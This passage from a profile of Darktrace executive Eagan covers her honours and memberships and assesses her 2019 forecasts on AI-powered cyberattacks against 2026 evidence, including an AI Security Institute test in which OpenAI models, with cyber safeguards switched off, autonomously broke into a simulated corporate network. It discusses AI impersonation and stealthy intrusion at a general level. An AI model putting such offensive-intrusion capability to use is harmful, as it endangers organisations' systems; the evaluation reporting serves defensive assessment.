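Her individual profile, which was still on the website in August 2026, describes what the adviser's job involves. Eagan oversees relationships with important customers, advises on products and strategy, and speaks for the company on AI and security, according to Darktrace. She also advises executives at other companies on adopting AI securely. The profile no longer mentions governing Darktrace's own use of AI. (It does carry the label "External member of the darktrace community", but so does the profile of the chief executive in Darktrace's *Ed Jennings*, so the label is no sign that she had left.)

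On 2 December 2026, Darktrace's *Our executive leadership team* did not list Eagan, Pearson or Stockdale, and Stephen Pickman was chief technology officer. Darktrace does not appear to have announced that Eagan was leaving, and she may have been absent for other reasons. Only three of the 14 people on the September 2025 list remained, and everyone on the new list ran the company or a department, so an adviser could easily be left off without giving up the role.

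## Honours, outside roles and public statements

Eagan received her personal honours between 2016 and 2020, mostly while she was chief executive. Darktrace's press releases are the main evidence for all but the last.

| Date | Honour | Given by | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Woman of the Year | Cyber Security Awards, London | Panel of judges |
| January 2017 | Most Creative People in Business | Fast Company | The magazine's senior editors |
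| February 2017 | Top five "coolest tech CEOs in Europe" | Business Insider | Unknown |
| September 2017 | AI Leader of the Year | Information Age's Tech Leaders Awards | Unknown |
| 2020 | First of 25 women leaders in cybersecurity | The Software Report | Nominations, then the publisher's assessment |

According to Darktrace, the judges for the 2016 award included people from the City of London police, the security company Kaspersky Lab and the University of Warwick. This award is probably the strongest of the five because an outside panel judged it. It seems to have rewarded commercial success, since her Cyber Security Summit biography says she won for introducing machine learning technology to the global market. Her World Economic Forum biography says "multiple organizations" named her Security Woman of the Year in 2016, but no source identifies a second.

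Eagan's AI Leader of the Year award from Information Age was also for running a business. According to Darktrace (2017), it honoured her as chief executive of a leading AI company, so it isn't evidence that she worked on the AI itself. The Business Insider list, a lighter honour, ranked 34 chief executives, and Darktrace noted that the heads of Spotify and Deliveroo were also in the top five.

Darktrace announced Eagan's Fast Company honour in January 2017, but the magazine's list of 100 people for that year seems to have come out in May, judging by a notice about another winner, MIT LIDS's *Kalyan Veeramachaneni Named One of Fast Company's Most Creative People In Business* (2017). The announcement therefore doesn't show that she was one of the 100 for 2017. She may have been on an earlier list or in a separate feature.

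The Software Report received hundreds of nominations in 2020. Its criteria included candidates' expertise, time in the industry, career progression and current post. The University of Pittsburgh's Pittwire notice *SCI Alumna Lisa Schreiber Named Among Top Women Leaders in Cybersecurity* repeats these criteria. The Software Report also considered how competitive each candidate's company was, so Darktrace's growth probably helped Eagan win first place.

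The Software Report's profile of her lists HP, Quest Software, Peregrine Systems and Oracle as earlier employers, so Zonebourse is not the only source for Peregrine and Quest. One sentence matches her World Economic Forum biography almost word for word, which suggests the details came from Eagan or Darktrace. The profile gives no titles or dates for these jobs, and it also leaves out Autonomy.

Her biographies also mention many more awards that belong to Darktrace. The total grows from over 20 in Worth magazine to over 50 in the Cyber Security Summit biography and more than 100 in one for a Fast Company event. Darktrace's awards include the World Economic Forum's Technology Pioneer award. Fast Company's honours are easy to confuse, because the magazine chose Eagan for one list and Darktrace for another, its Most Innovative Companies of 2018, as Cambridge Network reported. An undated speaker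 listing from MIT Technology Review credits the 100 awards to Darktrace and two honours to Eagan.

### Memberships and boards

While she was chief executive, Eagan belonged to the WSJ CEO Council, the Forbes Technology Council, Bloomberg Breakaway and the Economist's Evidence Initiative, according to her World Economic Forum biography. Membership of such groups mostly reflects the job a person holds, though the biography lists them next to her awards. Forbes charges members a fee. It is unclear from her biographies whether the other three were paid or by invitation, and the later ones omit all four groups.

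Eagan has no documented board seat at a company outside the Darktrace group. Biographies usually mention such seats, and hers include much smaller distinctions, so she probably didn't hold one when Darktrace was circulating those biographies.

### The 2019 article

Eagan's most detailed known public argument is *3 ways AI will change the nature of cyber attacks* (Dixon and Eagan, 2019), an article written with William Dixon for the World Economic Forum's website in June 2019. It starts with Emotet, a malicious program that spread through fake invoices sent by email. Emotet's makers had recently updated it to steal a victim's email and insert replies into existing conversations. These replies looked far more trustworthy than messages from strangers, but their generic text ("Please see attached") sometimes made people suspicious. With AI, Dixon and Eagan argued, the program could read each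 thread and write a reply to suit it, for thousands of victims at once.

The article made three forecasts:

- **Impersonation.** AI would learn how a person writes from their emails and social media, and produce messages "almost impossible to distinguish" from real ones.
- **Blending in.** Skilled intruders can already stay hidden in a network for months by moving slowly. AI would learn which channels a network normally uses and hide its own movements among them. It would also pick out the valuable data quickly.
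- **Speed and scale.** The most sophisticated attacks need skilled people to research a target. AI would do work of the same quality in a fraction of the time, against many more targets.

Dixon and Eagan concluded that defenders would need AI too, writing that "only AI can play AI at its own game." They expected older security tools to miss attacks that kept changing, and human teams to be too slow. In their view, AI should contain an attack as it happens, while people oversee its decisions and fix the underlying weaknesses afterwards.

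Eagan was joint chief executive of Darktrace, which sold that kind of defence. Her recommendation in the article is close to a description of Antigena, and the "legacy" tools she dismissed competed with Darktrace's products. She also had a large personal shareholding in the company, at least by 2021. The byline included her job, but she didn't mention in the article that Darktrace sold such software.

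This is a good reason to be wary of the recommendation, though people without a product to sell made the same case. Two months earlier, King and Rosen had argued on the same website that the best defence was more AI (*AI raises the risk of cyberattack*, 2019). They worked at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

It is unclear whether Eagan has changed her mind since, as no interview or talk from 2023 or later documents her views. MIT Technology Review and Foundry, an events company, both advertised her as a speaker after she became strategy chief, but the listings are undated and contain only her biography. SiliconANGLE's *Women in tech help shape the future of AI and cybersecurity* (2024) could be mistaken for an interview with her, but it is with a colleague, Nicole Carignan. Carignan said attackers had quickly adapted language models for their own use, and reported a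 135% rise in novel social engineering attacks. Her comments continue the earlier article's argument, but they are evidence of Darktrace's position rather than Eagan's.

### Checking the forecasts

Whatever Eagan's motives were, the forecasts can be checked. None of them had a date, however, which makes them easier to get right.

The forecast about speed has held up best. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported testing three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute had not planted a way in, and the network had gone through a security design review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two of the models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero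 Energy* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. That is the work of the "skilled technicians" in the 2019 article, although Dixon and Eagan were thinking mainly of research on a target's staff rather than breaking into a network.

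The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also seen "a marked rise" in real AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC found that attackers using AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than those without them, and spent little.

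The timing is less impressive, because Dixon and Eagan wrote that AI-powered attacks were "not a hypothetical future concept" in 2019, seven years before the rise the NCSC described. They also imagined malicious programs with AI built in, whereas the attackers in 2026 were mostly combining security-testing software with cheap general-purpose models.

So far, the evidence is against the forecast about blending in. The NCSC found the AI tools noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be designed for stealth. The figures would also omit any attack that defenders didn't notice. Zero Energy isn't evidence either way, because there was no one to hide from.

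The forecast about impersonation is harder to judge. In a World Economic Forum survey of 321 participants, 42% of organisations reported more phishing and social engineering in 2024, according to Axios' *AI seen as biggest cyber disruptor of 2025* (2025). A year later, speakers at Davos said phishing and impersonation were still increasing (Arab News, *AI fuels cyber threats but also offers new defenses, panel tells WEF*, 2026). Both reports fit the forecast, but neither shows how much of the increase was due to AI or tests the stronger claim that readers would hardly be able to tell a fake message from a real one.

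Outside its list of three predictions, the article also said that a new class of attackers, who wanted to alter data rather than steal it, would drive the future of cyber security. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. That doesn't rule out more attacks on the accuracy of data, but it gives little support for a general shift towards them.

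### Does defence need AI?

Eagan's claim that only AI can stop AI is the one closest to her commercial interest, and it has the weakest support. The article's example of a fast attack, WannaCry, spread through organisations in seconds without using AI. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier for the flaw WannaCry exploited, so an ordinary update would have protected computers from an attack that was too fast for people to stop.

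The NCSC took a similar view in November 2026, saying that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen and that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, had gone further in September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argued that attackers can automate more easily because they know when they have succeeded, while defenders often don't and have to act on systems that people are using. If AI wrongly blocks a connection, it may shut down the business it is supposed to protect. Chismon concluded that AI agents could not yet be relied on for defence.

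Chismon's objection applies much more to software that acts by itself than to software that only raises alerts. Dixon and Eagan also wanted people to oversee the AI's decisions. But if people have to approve each action, as in Antigena's human confirmation mode, that brings back the delay that AI was supposed to remove. The NCSC is still pursuing the idea, and is building a system called Cyber Shield that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

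*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. It found the field too varied for a single answer on which side AI would help. This conclusion is more cautious than Eagan's and fits the evidence better.

Still, Zero Energy gives her argument some new support. The network followed many recommended practices and was compromised anyway, so the basics may not be enough once attackers have models this good. The NCSC's reassurance in November was about attacks with cheaper, more widely available tools. After the test, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risk for every organisation. But nobody was defending the network, so the test can't show which kind of defence works. Repeating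 it with human defenders, and then with AI ones, would come much closer to testing Eagan's 2019 claim.
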